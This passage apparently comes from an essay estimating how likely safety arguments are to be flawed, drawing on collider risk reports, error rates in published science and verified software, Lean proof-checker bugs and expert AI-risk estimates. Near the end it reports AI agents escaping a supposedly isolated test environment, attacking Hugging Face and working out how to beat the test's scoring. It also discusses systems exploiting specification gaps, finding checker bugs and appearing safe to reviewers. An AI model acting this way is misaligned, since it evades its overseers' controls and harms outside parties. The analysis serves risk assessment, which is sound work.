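Dar and colleagues also made a mistake in concluding that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects that this does not follow from their bound on the risk. A bound of two in a billion per year adds up to one over 500 million years, so it allows a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that period. This mistake would have been possible even if the theory, model and calculation were all correct.

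### A gap found after five years

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in another part of the case for its safety. Some people had feared that a collision might shift empty space into a state of lower energy. The change, called *vacuum decay*, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues replied that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had already taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in its lifetime, so they put the probability of disaster below 2 in 10^36. For the rarer collisions between gold nuclei, their bound was 2 in 10^26.

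Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival so far does not show that vacuum decay is rare. Observers exist only in places it has not yet reached, however often it happens, so we could be here even if it wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because certain outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

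To repair the argument, Tegmark and Bostrom used the fact that the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters of this kind were common, most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that such disasters strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. Assuming that natural events trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in 10^12 per year. That risk is still tiny, but the bound is far weaker than the original one.

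Ord and colleagues present this as a proven flaw in an argument that was pivotal to RHIC's safety assessment. That is true for vacuum decay, but the strangelet bound seems unaffected, because it relies on explosions of other stars, which we could see and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom single out vacuum decay as the scenario that evidence from other planets and stars cannot limit.

Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that their repair contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet's chance of lasting a given time is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. This objection is strong for strangelets, black holes and asteroids, but seems weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming later wherever it had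 reached. Kent adds that, on more cautious assumptions, nature might trigger disasters only ten times as often as accelerators, rather than 1,000 times, which would make the bound a hundred times weaker.

### The same places in an argument about AI

Ord and colleagues' division carries over to AI, with two additions. The theory is now an account of how the system learns and acts. For the driverless shuttle, mechanics and the rules of a programming language cover most of it, because engineers wrote its one safety rule themselves. Engineers don't write most of a modern AI's behaviour but train the system on examples, so a safety argument needs a general account of what training produces. No such account is yet as well tested as the mechanics of braking. For instance, the common assumption that a system which behaves well in tests will behave well in use could be wrong for a system that can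 tell the two apart.

In an AI safety argument, the model is the world model. People respond to machines, whereas an asteroid doesn't change course when astronomers publish a forecast. Once staff in the business park learn that the shuttle always stops for them, some may start sprinting across in front of it. The assumption that nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second could therefore be adequate on the first day but fail within a month because the shuttle stops so reliably.

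The calculation may be a proof or a computed harm bound. A program that checks each step of a proof can catch most errors in the reasoning, but it may have bugs, and it can't check whether the proof's assumptions hold for the business park.

A safety argument can also fail because the system in use differs from the one the verifier examined. Suppose a mechanic replaces the shuttle's sensor with one that detects people only within 6 metres. The shuttle and a running person can close a gap of 7.1 metres before the shuttle stops, so a collision is now possible. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a shuttle that the company no longer operates. An AI company can create the same problem by retraining a model after its safety review or connecting it to new tools. The unit error on the Mars orbiter is this kind of failure as well as a calculation failure, because the project's documents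 required metric units and the navigators relied on them, but the program they received did not comply.

A safety argument for an AI can also fail in the specification. The collider reports addressed whether the Earth would be destroyed, which required no formal definition of harm because everyone knew what that meant and agreed that it would be terrible. For an AI, someone has to write such a definition, and the system may meet it while doing something its owners would call harmful. The shuttle's specification, for example, requires only that it never moves into a person. If people stand around the shuttle while it blocks an ambulance's route, it will stay where it is and still meet its specification.

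Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what X stands for. If X is a violation of the specification, a proof can rule it out while leaving the ambulance stuck. If X is the harm that people care about, the argument has the extra premise that meeting the specification prevents that harm. The reader deciding whether to approve the system needs X in the second sense. Writing S for an adequate specification and D for a match with the deployed system, the chance that the argument is sound becomes

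P(A) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(M | S, T) × P(C | S, T, M) × P(D | S, T, M, C)

This version is always correct, because each factor is conditional on everything before it. Dropping a condition amounts to assuming independence.

### Whether the parts fail independently

Ord and colleagues assume that the calculation is independent of the theory and the model. They don't assume that the theory and the model are independent, and they use Kelvin's case to show that these two can depend on each other.

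The assumption about the calculation is convenient but probably not quite right. A careless team is likely to build a worse model and make more calculation errors. Suppose half of all teams are careful and have a 1% chance of an inadequate model and a 1% chance of a wrong calculation, while the other half have a 20% chance of each. A reader who doesn't know which type of team she is dealing with should put each chance at 10.5%. If she treated the two as independent, she would get a 19.9% chance of at least one failure and a 1.1% chance of both, but the correct figures are 19.0% and 2.0%.

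If two necessary steps in an argument share a weakness, they tend to fail together. This makes the argument slightly more reliable than multiplying the steps' chances of being sound would suggest, but it nearly doubles the chance that both fail. That would be serious if the two were separate safety arguments, with the second meant to back up the first.

Dependence can also run the other way, because a more detailed model may be more adequate but harder to calculate with. Ord and colleagues mention that computers often approximate smooth equations with values on a grid, sometimes poorly. An AI team that adds detail to its world model may have to accept a rougher calculation.

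Both kinds of dependence appear in the RHIC review. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions for a strangelet disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough, a collision must be able to make one, and the lump must be negatively charged. They say that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. In their models, stronger forces between quarks push the charge towards negative but also make strange matter less stable. However, the estimates of stability and charge come from the same simplified models, so a mistake in those models could affect both. Kent similarly warns about combining the theoretical arguments with the bounds from cosmic rays, since the bounds also depend on theory.

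### The danger of multiplying guesses

Splitting an argument into parts can also give a false impression of precision. Yudkowsky describes a *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing the route to it into many stages, giving each a moderate-sounding probability and multiplying them. The result is often too low because people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded, hesitate to use probabilities very close to 100%, and overlook other routes to the same conclusion.

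For an argument of 30 independent steps, the result depends almost entirely on the guess:

| Guessed chance of error per step | Chance of at least one error in 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 20 | 79% |

Few people could say from experience whether a step in an unfamiliar physics paper is 99% or 99.9% likely to be correct. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. If someone divided the same reasoning into 60 steps and kept the guess of a one in 10,000 chance of error for each, the overall chance of an error would double. And some errors don't matter. Dar and colleagues deliberately chose pessimistic values, so their conclusion might still hold despite a small mistake in one of them, and the argument would still be sound in the sense used here.

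This warning is a reason not to treat the 0.3% as a measurement, and Ord and colleagues offer it only as an example. Their main point still holds because it doesn't depend on the multiplication. If every step is necessary, the probability of a flaw is at least the chance that the weakest step fails and at most the sum of the chances of failure for all the steps, whether or not the steps are independent. With 30 steps at one in 10,000 each, the probability of a flaw is between 0.01% and 0.3%, and even the lower figure is 50,000 times the stated bound.

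A safety argument for an AI is at least as likely to be flawed as its most doubtful part, which shows where more work would help. Suppose a reader thinks a machine-checked proof has a one in a million chance of being wrong, but the specification has a 5% chance of missing harms she cares about. The argument then has at least a 5% chance of being flawed, and a better proof checker can't lower that minimum.

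## How often checked arguments turn out to be wrong

Nobody has followed enough AI safety arguments for long enough to say what share of them were flawed. The reader of the AI report has to estimate the rate from other fields, where people have counted the errors in already checked papers, proofs and programs. These studies count very different things, so their figures need careful interpretation.

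### Published science

Ord and colleagues begin with how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers they have published. In MEDLINE, a database of articles from more than 5,000 biomedical journals, 6.3 of every 100,000 papers had been retracted, or about one in 16,000. The researchers who calculated this rate also used a statistical model to estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

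The modelled rate is 16 to 160 times the raw rate, and the only difference is how closely people checked. So if only a company's own staff have read a safety report closely, the lack of known mistakes is weak evidence that the report has none.

Ord and colleagues conclude that an argument's chance of being flawed is probably above one in 1,000. They treat retraction rates as a lower bound, since journals retract a paper only when other researchers notice a serious flaw. But their analysis excludes fraud, and only 62% of the retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. If the same share applies to the modelled range, that range falls to between 0.06% and 0.6%. They also allow that errors may be less common in the hard sciences than in applied fields such as medicine, though they give no figure.

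A much higher figure comes from a random sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, where roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed. One paper can contain dozens of such results. Most of the errors came from rounding and copying, and many probably didn't affect the paper's conclusions. Small errors do get past reviewers at leading journals, but 11% is not the chance that a paper's argument fails.

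Ord and colleagues base their estimate of arithmetic slips on hospitals, where staff do simple calculations and know that a life may depend on them. Across several studies, staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than health professionals and have more time to check, but that their error rate is not many orders of magnitude lower. Their estimate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a guess, though a reasonable one. It is ten times the rate they use for the steps of the RHIC argument.

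They also cite audits of spreadsheets in everyday use that found error rates of around 88%. This must be the share of spreadsheets with at least one error, since a spreadsheet with 88% of its cells wrong would be useless. Even if people rarely make a mistake in a single cell, a large spreadsheet will usually contain at least one.

Heavy use doesn't always expose an error. The standard library of the programming language Java included a common search routine for nine years before someone found that it failed on very large lists. AI safety arguments often concern conditions just as far from everyday use.

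### Proofs in mathematics and cryptography

Hardly anyone has counted how often mathematical proofs are wrong, so it is unclear whether they do better. The writer Gwern Branwen has collected cases in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and describes the evidence as anecdotal. The best-known is a remark that the mathematician Richard Hamming attributed to Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews new mathematics papers. Boas reportedly said that most of the new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were "plain wrong".

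This is one editor's impression, reported secondhand and without a definition of "wrong". Anders Sandberg asked a mathematician, who guessed that about 1% of papers were seriously flawed. The fifty-fold gap between the two guesses may partly reflect different definitions, because many faulty proofs can be repaired. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired a young mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, she did this without major changes to any theorem, except in one late paper that could not be saved. Counting only false theorems, rather than every gap, would reduce the number of flawed Hilbert papers from many to one.

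Any count of known errors leaves out those nobody has found yet, and an error can go unnoticed for centuries. Isaac Newton gave two proofs of a correct solution to a problem in probability. One proof was right, but the other was completely wrong, and nobody noticed for more than 250 years.

Cryptographers have an especially strong reason to look for errors in their work, because attackers can exploit them. They call a scheme "provably secure" if they can prove that anyone who breaks it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. In 2007, researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of this kind. The proof contained a mistake, and other researchers broke the scheme in 2009. We can't estimate an error rate from one case, but this one shows that a short proof written for experts, in a field that expects attacks, can be wrong for two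 years before anyone demonstrates it.

Programmers can also introduce mistakes when they turn a sound protocol into software. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data behind it. *Lie to Me* (2026) fed false evidence to four sets of tools that translate ordinary programs into this form, to see if they would accept it. It found 13 bugs, seven of which could let a false claim through. The developers have fixed six of those seven. Since the testers were hunting for bugs, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would meet one.

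### Programs with machine-checked proofs

The closest existing thing to a proof that an AI is safe is a proof that a program is correct, checked by another program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three programs with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each runs on a group of computers that store copies of the same data and must keep them consistent when a machine crashes or a message is lost. The researchers read the code, tested it under bad conditions and found 16 bugs.

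In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, writes random programs, runs each one through several compilers and compares the results. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested, even CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof.

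The bugs in these four verified programs were in the following places:

| Place of the bug | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 0 |
| Surroundings of the proved code (unproved code, network, disk, processor) | 11 | 8 |
| Verifier and its supporting tools | 3 | 0 |
| Proved code failing to do what the proof promised | 0 | 0 |

(The CompCert column leaves out a handful of cases in which the compiler crashed.)

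Most of the bugs come from the world model in the report's formula, or from code that the proof never covered. Chapar's method for keeping copies consistent, for instance, assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once. The software used a network connection that sometimes loses or repeats messages, so an old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, code generated from the proved part ran out of memory and crashed when one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use. Six of the CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof left out. The other two came from a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted the limit on the size of a certain number.

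In several AI tests in 2026, the people in charge wrongly assumed that the system under test was isolated from the outside world.

IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Their code had a safeguard against carrying out a request more than once, but the specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the safeguard off by changing seven lines, and the verifier still approved the program. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because the property they had proved, as they understood it, did not include this guarantee. Whether to count the omission as a flaw probably depends on what a user of IronFleet expected.

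The verifier bugs are more alarming, although none was in the part that does the reasoning. IronFleet's developers had packaged the proof-search program with incompatible library files, so it crashed on startup. The tool that read its output did not detect the crash and reported success. The system would therefore approve any program, including one that asserted a plain falsehood.

All three distributed systems had at least one bug, which would suggest a very high rate if they were a random sample. Even if only 37% of such systems had bugs, all three in a random sample would have them about one time in 20. But these were research prototypes, not a random sample, and Fonseca and colleagues advise care in generalising from so few. Whether a bug matters also depends on the harm the safety argument is about. Fonseca and colleagues mark only five of the 16 bugs as producing incorrect results,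 and none of those was in IronFleet. Most of the others crashed a server or weakened what the proof guaranteed. If the safety argument is about wrong results, two of the three systems had a relevant flaw.

The zeros in the bottom row are good evidence in favour of proofs. Fonseca and colleagues searched for errors in the protocols (the rules by which the computers reach agreement) for more than eight months and found none. Users and developers of four comparable systems without proofs had reported 12 such errors in one year. Yang and colleagues found errors in the middle part, where most of the optimisation happens, of every compiler they tested except CompCert. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case in which CompCert's development version produced wrong code. Fonseca and colleagues explain the lack of errors by redundancy, since proved code can violate a proved property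 only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it.

Adam Chlipala, who works on such proofs, argues in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) that even a modest theorem gives a lot of protection. Suppose a program finds the shortest route through a network, and its author proves only that every point on the route it returns is a real point in the network. The theorem isn't about security, but it still rules out a *buffer overflow*, a common fault that lets an attacker write data where it doesn't belong. An attacker who could do that could make the program return anything, which would make the theorem false. So a specification can stop attacks that its author didn't anticipate.

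This works for faults that break nearly everything at once, but not for an attack on something the specification leaves out. Chlipala's own example is Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets by measuring how long a processor's operations take. His remedy is to include time and hardware in the theorem. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, are less hopeful that this would be enough, because next year someone may discover another exotic processor feature that the model lacks. They point out that such an attack doesn't refute the proof, which remains true of the model it was about.

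Murray and van Oorschot also doubt that many people know what a given proof says. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, well enough to teach it. A web search for seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free" found more than 8,300 pages, although the project's website explains that its proofs don't guarantee either property. A company director who reads that an AI is "proved safe" will probably understand the proof more like the people who wrote those pages than like Pierce.

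### Bugs in the proof checkers

Until recently, it was fairly safe to treat the checker as the most reliable part of a computer-checked proof. Lean is a widely used *proof assistant*, a program in which people write proofs for a computer to check. A small core, the kernel, makes the final check of every step. A *soundness bug* in the kernel would let someone prove a false statement, and from that they could prove anything. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration that used Lean, says such bugs are rare but do exist.

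In autumn 2025, a few lines of code made the proof assistant Lean evaluate the same expression as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 by one method and 1 by another (Irving, 2025). That contradiction is enough to prove anything, including false statements. Lean's kernel had computed the value correctly, but the second method was a shortcut that also relies on Lean's compiler, which had a bug. A developer fixed it within five hours.

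In the summer of 2026, people began using AI to search Lean's kernel for bugs. On 22 July, the release notes of Lean (2026) reported a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found using an OpenAI model. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, according to the developers' post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the proof because it exploited a different, unrelated bug in each, as Lean's notes explain. The developers fixed Lean's bug an hour after it was reported.

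By 14 September, Lean's developers had fixed three more bugs that allowed false statements to be proved. An OpenAI researcher had reported all three using the company's internal models. One required overflowing a counter, which took at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. One bogus proof again got past nanoda too. That makes at least five soundness bugs fixed in under eight weeks. In the same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking an absurdly short proof of that theorem as correct, this time because of a fault in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel.

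Lean isn't unusually prone to soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz affair, mentions that people have found them in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, a long-established rival. People looked harder for these bugs in 2026 than before.

Bugs in a proof checker probably matter very little if a mathematician wrote the proof in good faith. According to Lean's developers, the three bugs they fixed in September need a deliberately constructed input, and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. But a proof that an AI is safe might well come from an AI, perhaps even the one whose safety is in question. If developers train a system to produce proofs that the checker accepts, they also reward it for finding bugs in the checker. The error rate for honest proofs would then be a poor guide to the error rate for the system's proofs,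 even if someone had measured it.

A theorem checked by a sound kernel may also fail to mean what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean theorems that researchers use to test AI systems. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 findings, of which a machine could confirm 398 as real defects. Some of the theorems were false as stated. Others were *vacuous*, meaning true only because their conditions can never be met. The 4,833 findings can't be turned into an error rate because they are warnings and may include harmless cases.

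### Which rate applies to an AI safety argument

The imaginary AI report is applied science, contains mathematics, and might include a machine-checked proof. Each description puts it in a different group with its own error rate. This is the *reference-class problem*. A probability based on past frequencies depends on which group of past cases someone counts, and the data don't determine which group is right.

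The choice makes a large difference. The next table uses the report's stated probability of one in a billion and keeps the earlier assumption that a flawed argument leads to catastrophe one time in 1,000.

| Rate borrowed for the flaw probability | Flaw probability | Resulting probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Retractions, raw | 0.0063% | 1 in 16 million |
| Retractions, modelled, low end | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
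| Retractions, modelled, high end | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mathematical proofs, Boas's impression | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

The results differ by a factor of almost 8,000, but even the lowest is about 64 times the stated figure of one in a billion. A reader who accepts the one in 1,000 for harm can therefore reject the stated figure without solving the reference-class problem.

The table probably exaggerates the spread, because it assumes the same chance of harm for every kind of flaw. If Boas counted every gap in a proof as an error, most of the errors he counted were harmless, so the chance of harm given such an error should be lower. A retraction usually means that something important was wrong, so the chance of harm should be higher. A reader estimating the chance of a flaw and the chance of harm given a flaw has to use the same definition of a flaw for both.

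She can do somewhat better by choosing a separate reference class for each part of the argument. Hamming recalls a colleague asking him to check a calculation of the chance that a test bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Hamming told him that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he didn't know about the formulas for how oxygen and nitrogen behave, since nobody could have done experiments at such energies. The colleague replied that he had wanted him to check the arithmetic, not the physics. Hamming's check was a reason to trust the calculation, but it didn't reduce the doubt about the physical model. Similarly, CompCert's record is evidence about proved code, and it would be wrong to use it for the specification or the world model of an AI.

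The collider reports are perhaps the most similar to the AI report, since they also claimed that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Their record is poor. Critics found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument from the Moon and another in the first bound on vacuum decay, and the repair of the second bound also drew an objection. But these are only a few arguments, and people remember them partly because critics found something wrong. They also received far more outside attention than most safety reports will, so a similar number of gaps in an ordinary report might never be found.

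These data best support a flaw probability between 1% and a few tens of per cent for a new AI safety argument that outsiders have reviewed but that has no record in use. The lower end is the top of the modelled retraction range, which is itself a lower bound for ordinary papers. An AI safety argument also needs a theory of what training produces and a specification of harm, and neither has the record that most published science can build on. The upper end reflects the verified systems, where careful people proved a great deal and still got something wrong about the systems' surroundings. The range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a reader who expects developers to review such arguments much more thoroughly than journals review papers could reasonably go lower.

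An error rate of one in 1,000 seems defensible only for a narrow claim that rests on a well-tested theory and has survived a long and determined search for errors, as CompCert's proved code did. Of the figures here, only the raw retraction rate is clearly lower for a whole argument, and it is low mostly because people seldom look closely enough to demand a retraction.

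## How likely harm is when the argument is wrong

If the reader of the AI report settles on, say, a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, she still can't work out the risk without knowing how likely harm is if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Published error rates measure only how often arguments fail, so they don't help estimate how often disaster follows.

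A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for thinking the system is safe, but it doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Unless the flaw itself points to a danger, the reader should return to roughly the probability of catastrophe she would have given without the argument. For advanced AI, people disagree enormously about that probability.

### Colliders and AI start from different places

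The LHC could destroy the Earth with a black hole only if it made one, the hole survived instead of evaporating at once as physicists expect, and it grew fast enough to matter. So a physicist who stops trusting the safety report would still have to believe several unusual things to expect a disaster. Ord and colleagues found no theoretical paper that treated these black holes as a hazard, but this is only weak evidence of safety because all the theoretical papers they found assumed that the holes would evaporate.

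Ord later published his own estimates in *The Precipice*. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he gives "unaligned" AI about a 1 in 10 chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within 100 years. He gives about 1 in 50 to five other dangers combined, including radical scientific experiments, so he considers AI at least five times as dangerous as all such experiments together. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and the post's author finds even that surprisingly precise for such a topic.

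Other experts' estimates vary much more. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer was 10%, the mean was 18.3%, and only about 10% of the invited researchers responded. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field has no consensus for an outsider to defer to.

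In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel of experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

The most extreme estimates of the chance of doom range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy had put it at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considered it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01%. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International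 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

The reader can't use one of these numbers directly in the formula, because she is assessing a single system and they cover all AI development over decades. The experts have also presumably allowed for laws and safety work they expect in the future. If her system is too weak to do much damage, the harm if flawed may be far below 10%. If it could overpower its owners, and the report was the only reason to think it wouldn't, the harm if flawed could be well above 10%.

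Still, she can use the estimates to see how much the total risk depends on the starting point. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a 10% chance of harm if it is, the total risk is one in 1,000, a million times the stated one in a billion. If the chance of harm given a flaw is instead 0.01%, the figure listed for LeCun, the total is one in a million, which is still a thousand times the stated figure.

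### What a review can and can't tell her

The flaw probability also depends on the starting point, even if the reviewers always do equally good work. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of the systems that companies submit for review are unsafe. Reviewers approve 1% of the safety arguments for unsafe systems and 90% of those for safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, they would approve 10 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and 8,100 of the 9,000 safe ones, so an approved system has a 0.12% chance of being unsafe. The same reviewers get quite different results if the share of unsafe systems changes:

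| Unsafe before review | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Chance that an approved system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 8,910 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10 | 8,100 | 0.12% |
| 50% | 50 | 4,500 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |

An argument that an unsafe system is safe must contain a flaw, so the probability that an approved argument is flawed is at least the figure in the last column. That figure rises about ninefold when the starting point goes from 10% to 50%, even though the reviewers are equally strict. Two people who fully agree about the quality of a review can therefore still disagree about how far to trust an argument that has passed it.

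In this example, approval divides the odds that a system is unsafe by 90. The reader would have to put those odds at about one in 11 million before approval to end up at one in a billion after it.

We can also work out the harm if flawed. Reviewers also approve some flawed arguments for safe systems. Suppose that 5% of the approved arguments for safe systems are flawed, and that every unsafe system causes harm. With a starting point of 10%, 415 of the approved arguments are flawed, and 10 of those are for unsafe systems, so the harm if flawed is 2.4%. With a starting point of 50%, it is 18%.

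Both figures are lower than the starting probability, but the probability of harm when an argument is flawed can also be higher. If only 0.5% of the approved arguments for safe systems had a flaw, it would be about 20%, given a starting probability of 10%. The rarer flaws are in arguments for safe systems, the more strongly a flaw suggests that the system is unsafe. Going back to the starting probability is therefore a rough rule, which can give a figure that is too high or too low depending on how common harmless flaws are.

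The least certain number in the illustration is the 1% of unsafe systems that reviewers approve. Measuring it would take a large collection of systems already known to be unsafe, each with a serious argument for its safety, and nobody has such a collection for catastrophic harm. If reviewers instead approved 10% of unsafe systems, a system with a 10% chance of being unsafe before review would have a 1.2% chance after approval. Reviewers could well approve a larger share of unsafe systems when the systems are more capable, because those systems may be better at appearing safe.

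### When the system looks for the gap

An AI that searches for the best way to reach a goal may in effect exploit a mistake in its safety argument without anyone intending it, whereas protons don't change their behaviour to exploit a mistake in a collider's safety report.

The driverless shuttle's specification doesn't cover its passengers. As long as the shuttle brakes hard only in emergencies, a standing passenger will seldom fall. Suppose the company then installs a planning program that looks for the shortest journey time the specification permits. Braking as late and as hard as possible saves a second or two per stop, so the program does it every time. Passengers are now injured regularly, even though the gap in the specification is the same.

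Suppose that 1,000 plans satisfy a specification and one of them is disastrous. A program that chose at random would pick the disastrous plan one time in 1,000, but a program that chose the highest-scoring plan would pick it every time if it scored best. A disastrous plan is more likely to score best than chance alone would suggest, because sacrificing something the specification leaves out can often raise a plan's score. Similarly, if a world model wrongly represents a dangerous action as harmless and useful, a planner that relies on the model will tend to choose that action.

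In the summer of 2026, capable AI agents at OpenAI exploited a gap of this sort during a cybersecurity test. They got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses the case to explain how an AI can take dangerous or illegal steps towards a goal that people have set. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to beat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The testers' mistaken assumption of isolation allowed real harm, though the damage was nowhere near a catastrophe. The agents were working on a hacking test, so the incident is poor evidence about how an AI with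 an ordinary job would behave.

Not every flaw gives the system something to exploit, and a weak system may never find a gap that a stronger one would use. The harm if flawed is an average over all these cases, so a few severe flaws can account for most of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of flaws have no effect on safety, 9% leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the remaining 1% are exploitable and leave a 50% chance. The average chance of catastrophe is then about 0.6%, and roughly 85% of that comes from the exploitable flaws. An estimate based on the typical flaw would be far too low.

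### The risk of dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues mention a worry that their reasoning proves too much. Any argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world might be flawed, so nobody can completely rule out that it will. With billions of lives at stake, even a minute probability of this might seem to make dropping the pencil unacceptable, and the same would apply to every other action.

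They reply that no one knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the expected losses cancel out. To choose between actions, the reader needs the difference between the probability of catastrophe if she acts and if she doesn't. With the pencil, she has no reason to think this difference is anything but zero.

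This answers the objection, but it also makes the formula harder to apply to AI. Unlike with dropping a pencil, people have proposed ways that releasing an AI system could lead to disaster, such as the system exploiting a gap in its specification. But refusing to release a system could also lead to deaths, if it would have helped to prevent a pandemic or a war. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly, at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which gives some idea of how large the other dangers might be. A company could fairly argue that its system reduces some of those other dangers, but it would have to give reasons, and those might be flawed too.

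### Pascal's mugging

Another objection compares the reasoning to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment about a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that a simple expected-value calculation favors handing over the wallet. The objection is that if huge stakes can outweigh any doubt, whoever describes the biggest disaster can dictate what everyone else does.

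The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that the mugging objection is reasonable in general, but considers it irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". He puts the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation at roughly one per 10 million flights, and suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species.

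A critic can answer that Price has shown only that people *claim* large probabilities, which a mugger might do too. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that data don't support such figures. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people can't prove or disprove the predictions.

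Price answers that risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers there estimated the risk at about one in 100, without large statistical trials. The comparison makes the AI estimates look somewhat better founded than they are, because the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the seals that failed. Price himself notes that it was unusually clear who the experts were in that case.

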